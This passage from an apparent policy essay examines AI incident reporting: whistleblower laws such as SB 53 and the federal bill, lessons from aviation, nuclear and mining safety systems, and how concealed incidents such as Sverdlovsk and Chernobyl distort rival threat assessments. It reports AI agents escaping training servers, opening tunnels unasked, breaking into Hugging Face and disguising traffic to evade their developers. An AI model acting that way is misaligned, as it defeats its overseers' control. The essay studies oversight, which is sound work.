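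New York's RAISE Act has no such provisions. According to Sayidali and colleagues, though, New York's general whistleblower law, unlike those of other states, can protect employees who report something other than a legal violation.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with bipartisan support on May 15, 2025, would protect many more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let a foreign entity obtain advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning to OpenAI's board about foreign theft fits this last category.

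The bill protects reports to superiors, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. An employee who proved retaliation could get the job back, along with double back pay and compensation. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify a serious flaw in its wording. Because the bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, the employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. A company could cite almost any response in its defence.

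They also note that the bill would not cover researchers at independent testing organisations that have only an unpaid partnership with the developer, although these researchers may see that a developer has misreported a test. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but it would not forbid the company from writing one. SB 53 does forbid this, at least for covered employees. The difference matters because employees often cannot tell which agreements a court would enforce.

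The bill had not become law by December 2026. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no further step more than a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress had not settled the final text at the start of December.

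### Firings in 2025 and 2026

Several AI employees have said that their companies fired them for raising safety concerns, but none of these disputes has yet shown that the new protections work. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in June 2026. Kim alleges in his complaint that his supervisor rejected safety measures for the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to company leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported no reply from xAI. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the firing, so Kim has to rely on older California law.

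The dispute closest to incident reporting began around October 1, 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been a contact for independent evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reported these accounts. The article is an argument by advocates for whistleblowers, but it also gives OpenAI's position that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they deny.

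Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is inside OpenAI. SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate, because it does not list independent evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. The three say their dismissal will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire them, because colleagues who do not know those reasons will see only that people who talked to evaluators lost their jobs.

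Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, since employees told Reuters things about the German wiki that OpenAI had not chosen to publish. But outside researchers had already found the agents' posts, so the employees were adding to a story that was coming out anyway.

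In September 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs lost an attempt to block a whistleblower whose data indicated that an AI tool was harming veterans' claims (Santiago, 2026, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*). The department had approved his blog before it let him go.

### Do whistleblowers make concealment unsafe?

A developer that hides an accident needs everyone who knows about it to stay silent. Suppose 20 people know, and each has a 5 percent chance of telling an outsider who can expose the accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. By the earlier arithmetic, a penalty for concealment a little over half as large as the loss from exposure would then make reporting the better choice for the developer. If a conspicuous firing cuts each person's chance of telling to 1 percent, the chance of exposure falls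 to 18 percent, and the penalty would have to be about four and a half times the loss from exposure.

The calculation assumes that the 20 people decide independently, which makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the same firing frightens all of them. Managers can also limit how many people know. Hundreds of doctors and nurses treated Beijing's SARS patients, but only the few people who read the logs may know about an accident during AI training.

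Those few must also recognise the danger, which Alibaba's engineers at first failed to do with ROME. This problem has little to do with either country's laws. Li misidentified the virus but still gave useful advice, whereas an engineer who mistakes an AI's escape for a network fault will not know there is anything to report.

Employees of AI developers also have difficulty proving their claims. Inspectors could test Jiang's claim by visiting a hospital and counting patients, but the records of a training run are on the developer's servers. An employee who speaks out without copying them is easy to contradict, but copying them gives the company a reason to dismiss or sue.

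In China, the condition least likely to be met is that insiders expect to be protected. They do have someone to report to who can act, because the central government can punish officials and stop a project once it is convinced. But a report made through official channels may pass through people who want the matter hidden, and an insider who goes around them risks detention or prison. Jiang was a senior army doctor with a national reputation, which probably made him harder to punish in 2003. A young engineer at an AI company would not have that standing.

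American protection for employees who speak out is also patchy, but when nobody has been hurt, the greater weakness is the lack of anyone to report to who can act. Some employees have gone to the press despite risking their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit, but a newspaper can only embarrass a developer, not inspect its servers. California's Attorney General can investigate, but if the accident falls outside SB 53's definitions and the developer has followed its framework and has not lied, there may be no violation to punish. Federal officials showed in June 2026 that they could force a company to withdraw a model, but no law names the office an employee should contact to get them to consider it.

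## How hiding an incident affects learning at home

When an AI accident becomes public, regulators and newspapers can hold the developer responsible, and other developers can check whether their own models could fail in the same way. If the developer hides the accident, the others don't know to check, and the same failure may happen several times in one country before every developer has fixed it.

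### Six developers with one flaw

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers share many flaws, because they build similar models by similar methods.
2. An incident can reveal a flaw that nobody had noticed.
3. Other developers can fix the flaw if somebody tells them about it.
4. If nobody tells them, each developer has to find the flaw alone, often through an incident of its own.

Developers do seem to share flaws. Alibaba's ROME, OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude models all made network connections that their developers had not intended.

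A made-up example illustrates how much sharing could help. Six developers have the same flaw, and each has a 20 percent chance per year of an incident because of it. A developer that has an incident fixes the flaw and has no more incidents from it. If nobody shares, each developer's chance of an incident within three years is 1 − 0.8^3, or 48.8 percent, so the expected number of incidents in the country is 6 × 0.488, or about 2.9.

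Now suppose that the first developer to have an incident reports it, and all six immediately fix the flaw. The country then has at most one incident, and it has none only if all six developers get through all three years without one. The expected number is 1 − 0.8^18, or about 0.98, so sharing prevents about two incidents in three. The reduction would be smaller with fewer developers to warn. With only two, sharing would lower the expected number from 0.98 to 0.74.

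No real report produces a perfect fix everywhere on the same day. Engineers need time to understand what happened, and a fix that works for one model may only partly work for another. The benefit shrinks quickly under less generous assumptions:

| What the other five developers do after the first incident | Expected incidents in three years |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they do not hear of it | 2.93 |
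| Fix the flaw at once | 0.98 |
| Fix the flaw after six months | 1.50 |
| Halve their yearly risk at once, from 20 to 10 percent | 2.03 |

Even the half-effective fix prevents almost one incident in three. But these figures follow from the assumptions, and finding out how much organisations change after another organisation's accident would take evidence.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

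Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, looked for such changes in the space industry, using data on more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study in strategy+business, organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure a year later, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

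Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learn poorly from near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. Atlantis completed its mission, and NASA barely investigated. A few months later foam broke off Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

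OpenAI had a comparable warning weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when one of its teams saw disallowed internet access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

The rocket study provides limited evidence about concealment because its data contain few hidden failures to compare with the open ones. Launch failures are hard to conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) pointed out.

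The statistics are also open to doubt. Madsen and Desai predicted the outcome of each launch from running totals of earlier successes and failures, a common method in this field. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the method on 1,000 sets of random data in which no learning took place, and it gave a statistically significant result more than 99 percent of the time. This happens because the total of successes rises between failures while the total of failures stays the same, and every such stretch ends in a failure. The method therefore makes successes appear to raise the risk of failure and failures appear to lower it, even when the outcomes are random. Using a better method, the same paper found no direct evidence that liver transplant surgeons learned from failed operations. It did not reanalyse the rocket launches, so Madsen and Desai may still be right, but the 89 percent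 figure is weak evidence.

American coal mines provide evidence on learning from other people's accidents. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* used data on fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006, 938 of them according to a summary by BYU, his university. A fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 percent for two years, then the effect faded and was gone within about five. At other American mines, the chance fell by only 2.5 to 3 percent. If the five other developers in the example reduced their risk by 3 percent after hearing of an incident, the expected number would fall only from 2.93 to 2.88.

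A small change across a whole industry can prevent more accidents than a large change in one place. The mines in Madsen's data had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 percent cut would prevent about one a year. A single mine would have, on average, one fatal accident every 250 years, so an 85 percent cut there for two years would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the benefit of an accident report goes to people who had nothing to do with the accident, so the organisation that had it has little reason to share the report.

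An AI incident report could be more useful to other developers than news of a mining accident is to other mines. Madsen suggests that deaths at one mine remind managers elsewhere of dangers they already know. Engineers who read that an agent escaped through a particular gap in a network filter learn exactly what to look for.

Mines may also become safer because inspectors arrive rather than because managers learn. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining*, found that after a death at an American mine, government inspections and penalties increase and the rate of less severe accidents falls by 10 percent. Concealment would prevent this too, since a regulator cannot send inspectors to an accident it has not heard about.

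### What airlines and nuclear plants share

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, says one reason for creating a national reporting system was that United's warning had not reached other airlines.

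United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, that some crews found the wording of clearances confusing, so it was not concealing anything. The FAA said it did not know what to do with the information, according to Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, who was quoted by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. Reporting to the regulator was not enough to save the TWA flight, because the report went no further.

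The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. It then asked NASA, which could not punish anyone, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976. NASA removes the names from each report and passes on the lessons, while the FAA offers people who report some protection against fines and the loss of their licences. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

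By April 2026 the system had collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents this prevented. The reports also can't be used to measure how common each problem is, because people choose what to send in. But they clearly contain information that the regulator could not get by asking for it directly, since it received hardly any reports when it tried that in 1975.

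A nuclear accident in the United States also followed warnings that were not shared. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor's core melted. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at American reactors from the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers about those cases. A similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had led one of the manufacturer's senior engineers to warn, thirteen months before the accident, that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody acted on the warning.

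The government knew about the Davis-Besse incident, and the utility that ran Three Mile Island later sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for $4 billion for not passing on what it knew. According to *TMI Lessons*, a blog post by Devanney that is critical of nuclear regulation, the court found that the NRC had done enough by listing the incident in a routine monthly report to all plants. But operators learned nothing useful from that listing. An annual summary of anonymous AI incidents, like the ones California and New York plan, could fail in the same way.

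*Nuclear (Information) Power* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how the NRC and the industry each built systems for sharing operating experience after the accident. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members include every operator of an American nuclear plant. INPO collects and analyses candid accounts from plant employees, then sends the results to its members and the NRC, who agree not to share them further without its consent.

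A campaign group asked the NRC for INPO's reports in 1984. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled seven to four that the NRC could refuse because INPO provided the reports voluntarily and did not normally make them public. ASRS hides who reported an incident but lets anyone read the lessons in its database, while INPO also hides the lessons from people outside the industry.

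These systems are hard to copy. Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine American industries, found that only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined a rail version of ASRS, even though NASA ran it too. They doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a system, because the companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models and training data. Labour unions helped to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI laboratories have almost no unions.

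In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, laws that require reports only after an injury leave out most of the incidents developers could learn from.

### Could a censoring state learn just as well?

INPO suggests that an industry can learn from incidents without publicizing them. Engineers trying to prevent an accident need the logs from the last one, and a newspaper is a poor way to deliver them. A state that censors the news could therefore learn as well as an open one, if developers report honestly and officials pass the lessons on. In the six-developer example, the expected number of incidents is 0.98 if the first report promptly reaches all six developers, whether through a ministry or a newspaper.

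China might be able to combine incident data better than the United States, because Beijing can order every developer to use the same reporting system. American reporting of AI incidents could become as fragmented as its reporting of cybersecurity incidents. According to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 separate cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and this makes the data hard to combine.

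Coal mining is the best Chinese example of safety improving under censorship. By official figures, accidents killed nearly 7,000 coal miners in 2002 and 333 in 2018, while coal output more than doubled. Local officials have manipulated some accident figures to stay under their death ceilings, but they would have had to hide thousands of deaths in 2018 to account for most of this fall. The government closed thousands of small mines, encouraged owners of the larger ones to mechanise, and punished managers and officials after disasters.

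This record shows that a country without a free press can make a dangerous industry safer. It is weaker evidence that secrecy does not harm learning, because Chinese journalists covered many of the worst mining disasters of the 2000s and the government has often published the results of its investigations. Miners and regulators had also known for generations that methane explodes and tunnels flood. The government mainly had to make mine owners act on this knowledge, whereas AI developers often do not know what can go wrong until it happens.

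A Chinese rule on software flaws is more relevant to how new knowledge spreads. Since September 2021, companies that discover a security flaw in their own software or network equipment have had to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Outside researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the ministry promptly warned every company with the same flaw, the rule would help companies learn while giving criminals little help.

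The ministry's treatment of Alibaba shows a weakness, because it put informing the state ahead of repairing a software flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at the company's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many websites and companies used. The engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains Log4j and could fix the flaw. In December the ministry suspended the cloud division for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats, because the division had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Telling the maintainer first was the quickest way to protect users everywhere, including in China.

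Microsoft has suggested that the rule may also let the Chinese state stockpile flaws for use in attacks. A government that wanted to exploit a flaw would have a reason to delay warning the companies that could fix it. American intelligence agencies have also kept software flaws secret for their own use, but American law does not require companies to tell them about every flaw the companies find.

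The rule would help little with most of the AI incidents that worry safety researchers. A gap in a network filter might count as a security flaw, but a model's tendency to deceive its developer probably would not.

### What publicity adds

Outsiders can check facts that are public. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude found a mathematical attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explained that such a result is easy to verify because the finder can share the code, and anyone can run it on a weakened version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the secret keys. Claude's subtler result on AES, a widely used cipher, was harder to check, and experts had to confirm that the theorem meant what it seemed to mean.

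AI accidents are usually more like the AES result. A developer can sincerely give the wrong explanation for why a model misbehaved, and engineers elsewhere may then fix the wrong thing. Outsiders have already supplied facts that OpenAI had not published. Researchers reconstructed the deleted pages of the German wiki, and Transluce brought evidence about the government websites. A ministry could hire its own experts for this work, but it would have to know in advance whom to ask.

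Publicity also puts pressure on people who already have the facts. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The FAA already had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since late 2021. In March the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, issued urgent recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB later held three days of public hearings. Good upward reporting had given the government the warning signs, but officials changed the routes only under the pressure of a public disaster.

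Other studies are consistent with this, though they don't separate publicity from regulation. *No Firm Is an Island* examined large airlines worldwide between 1981 and 2011 and found that how strong and active the industry's monitoring bodies were affected how fast airlines learned from failures. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. The companies may simply have become more careful because they didn't want to have to report a breach. Having to report privately to a Chinese ministry could have the same effect if companies feared the ministry enough.

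Publicizing an incident helps small developers and foreign researchers because the information can reach them without anyone having to identify them first. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can reach everyone who runs an American reactor because there are few operators and each needs a licence. Nobody has a complete list of the companies, universities and hobbyists who train AI models or adapt models that others have released. A confidential group of the largest laboratories would leave out most of them, probably including any who had already solved the problem that caused the incident.

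In the six-developer example, withholding reports from the other country leads to more incidents. Suppose three of the developers are Chinese and three American, and each country shares every report at home but none with the other. The expected number of incidents in each country is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 0.87, for a total of 1.73. That is much lower than the 2.93 expected if no developer shares, but far higher than the 0.98 expected if all six learn from the first incident. Sharing between the countries would reduce each one's expected incidents from 0.87 to 0.49, so each would gain from the other's openness even if it cared only about accidents at home.

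### What disclosure costs

Publicity can also discourage the reports it depends on if it brings blame, and organisations tend to blame too much. Amy Edmondson, a management scholar quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5 percent, but said that their organisations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy. In BYU's summary of the mining study, Madsen recommends that investigators focus more on what happened and less on whom to punish.

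Lawsuits have a similar effect. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. Companies that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, so even an honest investigator finds little. For AI, this could be worse than a late report, because if a developer stopped saving its training logs, neither the developer nor anyone else could learn from an accident during training.

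Full protection from lawsuits would leave victims without evidence, and a regulator that promised never to punish anyone would lose much of its power to deter carelessness. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, and they suggest creating separate ones, as aviation does. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), while airlines must still report serious accidents to the authorities, who can investigate them openly.

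The hardest drawback of disclosure to avoid is that it can help attackers. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about hazards is critical to safety, but that sharing security weaknesses carries risks. An account of how somebody stole a frontier model's weights would help other thieves until every developer had fixed the same weakness. Describing how an AI agent got out of one company's training servers is less dangerous once the company has repaired them, because few outsiders could attack such servers from within.

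On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to avoid this harm by disclosing part of what they knew. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a dangerous discovery rather than an accident, but it raised the same problem of what to publish. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and urged everyone to switch to those standards faster.

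Partial disclosure works unusually well here because the fix does not reveal the flaw. A bank can start replacing its old cryptography without knowing how the attack works. But Anthropic had published its work on HAWK in much more detail in July, explaining in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the findings did not currently affect any production systems. Both decisions seem reasonable, since people were relying on the cryptography only in the first case.

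The December statement still leaves outsiders dependent on the companies and the government. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But independent cryptographers cannot check it themselves. The companies also say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without the dates outsiders cannot tell whether that meant days or months. The companies may have a good reason to hide the dates, which could help a rival work out how quickly a model can find such weaknesses. That reason will weaken as organisations replace the old cryptography, but the companies have not said when they will publish the rest.

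## How a hidden incident changes a rival's threat assessment

When a government hides an AI accident, rival intelligence services may still detect part of it. They then have to explain what they detected without help from anyone who knows what happened, and their explanation can be far more or far less alarming than the truth.

### From a fragment to a threat

A hidden accident can come to look like a threat in four steps:

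1. A foreign service detects part of an event, such as strange network traffic or a minister's sudden visit to a remote city.
2. It discounts the official account, because it knows that the government giving the account censors bad news.
3. It fills the gap with guesses about what the other side can do and what it intends.
4. Planners prepare for the worst guess that seems plausible.

Analysts can reasonably give little weight to a rival government's claim that an intrusion was an accident if they think it would usually lie about a deliberate one. Suppose they detect an intrusion and think there is a 60 percent chance that it was an accident and a 40 percent chance that it was deliberate. The other government then says it was an accident. If the analysts believe it would say so after every accident and after 90 percent of deliberate intrusions, the statement raises their estimate of the chance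 of an accident only to 62.5 percent. If they believe it would lie about only 10 percent of deliberate intrusions, the same statement raises their estimate to about 94 percent.

If being unprepared for a hostile operation would do ten times as much harm as preparing needlessly, planners should prepare whenever they see more than a 10 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They would then prepare against the government they distrust, even though they think an accident is more likely, but not against the one they trust. This calculation leaves out the risk that the other side will detect the preparations and misread them in turn.

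Silence also gives analysts information. If they initially see a 60 percent chance that an incident was an accident, and the government involved never announces deliberate operations, its silence lowers that chance only to 57 percent when it hides 90 percent of its accidents. The chance falls to 13 percent if the government normally announces 90 percent of them. An American developer's silence could therefore alarm Beijing more than a Chinese developer's silence would alarm Washington, provided Chinese analysts believe that American companies usually disclose accidents.

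### The hypothetical case, seen from abroad

Suppose that the hypothetical research model belongs to a Chinese developer, and that the outside systems it reaches belong to a hospital group and an electricity company in the United States. American investigators trace the intrusion to the developer's servers. They have three explanations to choose from:

| Explanation | What would support it | Why that evidence could mislead |
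|---|---|---|
| Accident | Haphazard targets and an abrupt stop | Attackers who realised that somebody had noticed them would also stop abruptly |
| Test of a cyberweapon | Attempts on many kinds of system, with little damage | A model in training also tries many approaches |
| Attack, or preparation for one | Disguised traffic and a hidden way back in | A model may disguise its traffic to evade its own developer, and Alibaba's ROME opened a tunnel without being asked |

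US officials could ask the Chinese government about the intrusion, but it might not know, since China's rules would probably not have required the developer to report it. Chinese officials might then honestly deny that anything had happened. If US officials later proved where the intrusion came from, that denial would look like a lie, and they would be less likely to believe the next denial.

The same could happen with the countries reversed. California's SB 53 would probably not require an American developer to report the escape, so American officials might know just as little about it when Chinese officials called.

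Analysts can take the possibility of an accident more seriously than they could a few years ago, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic has admitted that Claude models reached real servers during security tests. Each honest disclosure makes it easier to believe that the next incident was an accident, even at another company. It also makes it easier for a government to blame a deliberate attack on a runaway model.

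Older accidents provide better evidence of how governments behave when they have only fragments to go on.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter on a vent. An official list later named 68 dead. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax was common in the region and livestock south of the city did die of it that month.

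In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

By March 1980 most American agencies had concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons programme at the site, which would violate a 1972 treaty. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* reasonably counted Soviet silence as evidence, because Moscow usually announced natural epidemics. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them.

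Some experts made the opposite mistake and believed the Soviet explanation. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He distrusted the intelligence, which was mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who lived in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their version in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and blamed all the deaths on infected meat. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

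In February 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, told President George Bush that the Americans had been right. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Meselson's team was able to visit the city in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team relied on the list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families.

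*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traces where 66 patients probably spent their days in the first week of April. It places 57 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Animals died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of April 2 and rarely did so again that month. Contaminated meat would not have produced cases that lined up with the wind.

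American analysts had been right that there was a leak, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the weapons programme who defected, revealed that the programme was larger than they had alleged. They may have greatly overestimated the size of the leak. A 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency report put the release at up to 10 kilograms of spores, while Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The amount mattered because a tiny release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. American specialists in biological weapons rejected the low estimate, and the question remains unsettled.

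The cover-up also made a weaker accusation more persuasive. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration cited Sverdlovsk alongside a claim that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Investigators eventually found the toxin claim unsubstantiated, but Moscow was in a poor position to rebut it while lying about anthrax.

### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986. Soviet leaders were secretive about the accident, but at first they were also poorly informed. The first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that the fire was out and nobody needed to leave the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).

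Two days after the Chernobyl explosion, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Managers sent hundreds of employees away, although nobody could find a leak. High readings then appeared elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland, and weather data showed that winds had carried the radioactivity from the east, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. Sweden spent a day demanding information before Moscow issued a 44-word statement, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*.

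The statement gave no casualty figures. The next day Moscow said two people had died, while a resident of Kiev told a reporter by telephone that 80 had died at once and about 2,000 more on the way to hospital. UPI (1986) published her account and labelled it unconfirmed. Mould records less careful newspaper headlines, including one in the *Daily Mirror* that 2,000 were feared dead and one in the *New York Post* about 15,000 bodies in a mass grave. Two people had in fact died on the first day, and the initial death toll reached 31.

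Some American officials made a similar error. In a government memo, they called the Soviet figure "preposterous" and claimed that the whole intelligence community agreed. They wrongly assumed that about 100 people had been close to the reactor, and they knew of images showing fire engines and other crews at the site. But few people worked the night shift, and the crews had arrived after the explosion.

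Senator Patrick Leahy said after a CIA briefing that the toll "could be two, 12 or two dozen" and that he had seen nothing to confirm 2,000, the Asbury Park Press reported. The most extreme figures came from the press, not intelligence agencies.

Foreigners were wrong about the early deaths from Chernobyl, but they had good reason to distrust Moscow. According to secret Politburo records, 3,454 people were in hospital by May 6, 367 of them with radiation sickness. The records for May 8 show that the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths run into the thousands and remain disputed.

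### COVID-19

American agencies still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, largely because China has withheld the data that might settle the matter. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization said that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

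The agencies' latest published judgements date from January 2025, when the CIA, previously undecided, began to favour a research-related origin for COVID-19, but with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the change came from a fresh analysis of existing intelligence rather than new evidence, and that the CIA still considered a natural origin plausible. The FBI and the Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory origin. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural one, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

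The agencies have made little progress on the virus's origin despite their efforts. In May 2020 a federal laboratory in California had already given equal weight to a laboratory accident and a natural origin (IANS, 2026), and the agencies as a group were still split almost five years later. But by 2023 they had agreed that China did not develop the virus as a biological weapon, so the withheld data did not push them towards the worst explanation, as the four steps might suggest it would.

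Politicians have been more certain than the analysts. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, asserted that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. In the ODNI statement *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, she accused officials of suppressing the truth. A Chinese reader could easily mistake such statements for the settled view of American intelligence.

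The United States has also kept some of its records secret. When Gabbard's office released the January 2025 assessment after a lawsuit, it and seven other departments and agencies withheld parts of the text, according to a letter from ODNI (2026). A retired CIA officer who helped review the intelligence says the reports stayed readable after redaction, which undercuts the office's claim that it cannot release more (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*). Outsiders therefore cannot check how the agencies reached their different conclusions, or whether politics influenced them.

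### Errors in both directions

An analyst who assumed that Moscow was lying would have been right about its tainted-meat explanation in 1980 but wrong about its count of two deaths at Chernobyl in 1986. Trusting Moscow would have reversed those results. Concealment therefore makes both false alarm and false reassurance more likely, and false reassurance can do as much harm as false alarm. If Meselson's view had prevailed in Washington, the United States might have put less pressure on the Soviet Union over a biological weapons programme that did exist.

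Three famous cases cannot show how often concealment misleads a rival. A rival could not misread an accident it never noticed, and historians may not know about such accidents either. The cases also do little to support the fourth step, because no government went to war or mobilised over them. After Chernobyl, the United States offered Moscow help. Sverdlovsk did more lasting damage because it became central to the American case that the Soviets cheated on treaties.

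An AI incident could leave governments much less time to reconsider their first assessment. Governments argued about Sverdlovsk for thirteen years and did not have to decide immediately how to respond. Officials who find a foreign intruder in the power grid may have to decide within hours whether to shut down equipment or strike back.

### Why a government may still hide an incident

Political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government may hold information that would help others enforce an international rule, but revealing it could expose spies or surveillance methods. Companies face a similar choice when the information would help their competitors. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations can ease the dilemma if they can receive such information and keep it confidential, as the International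 Atomic Energy Agency does with intelligence about nuclear programmes.

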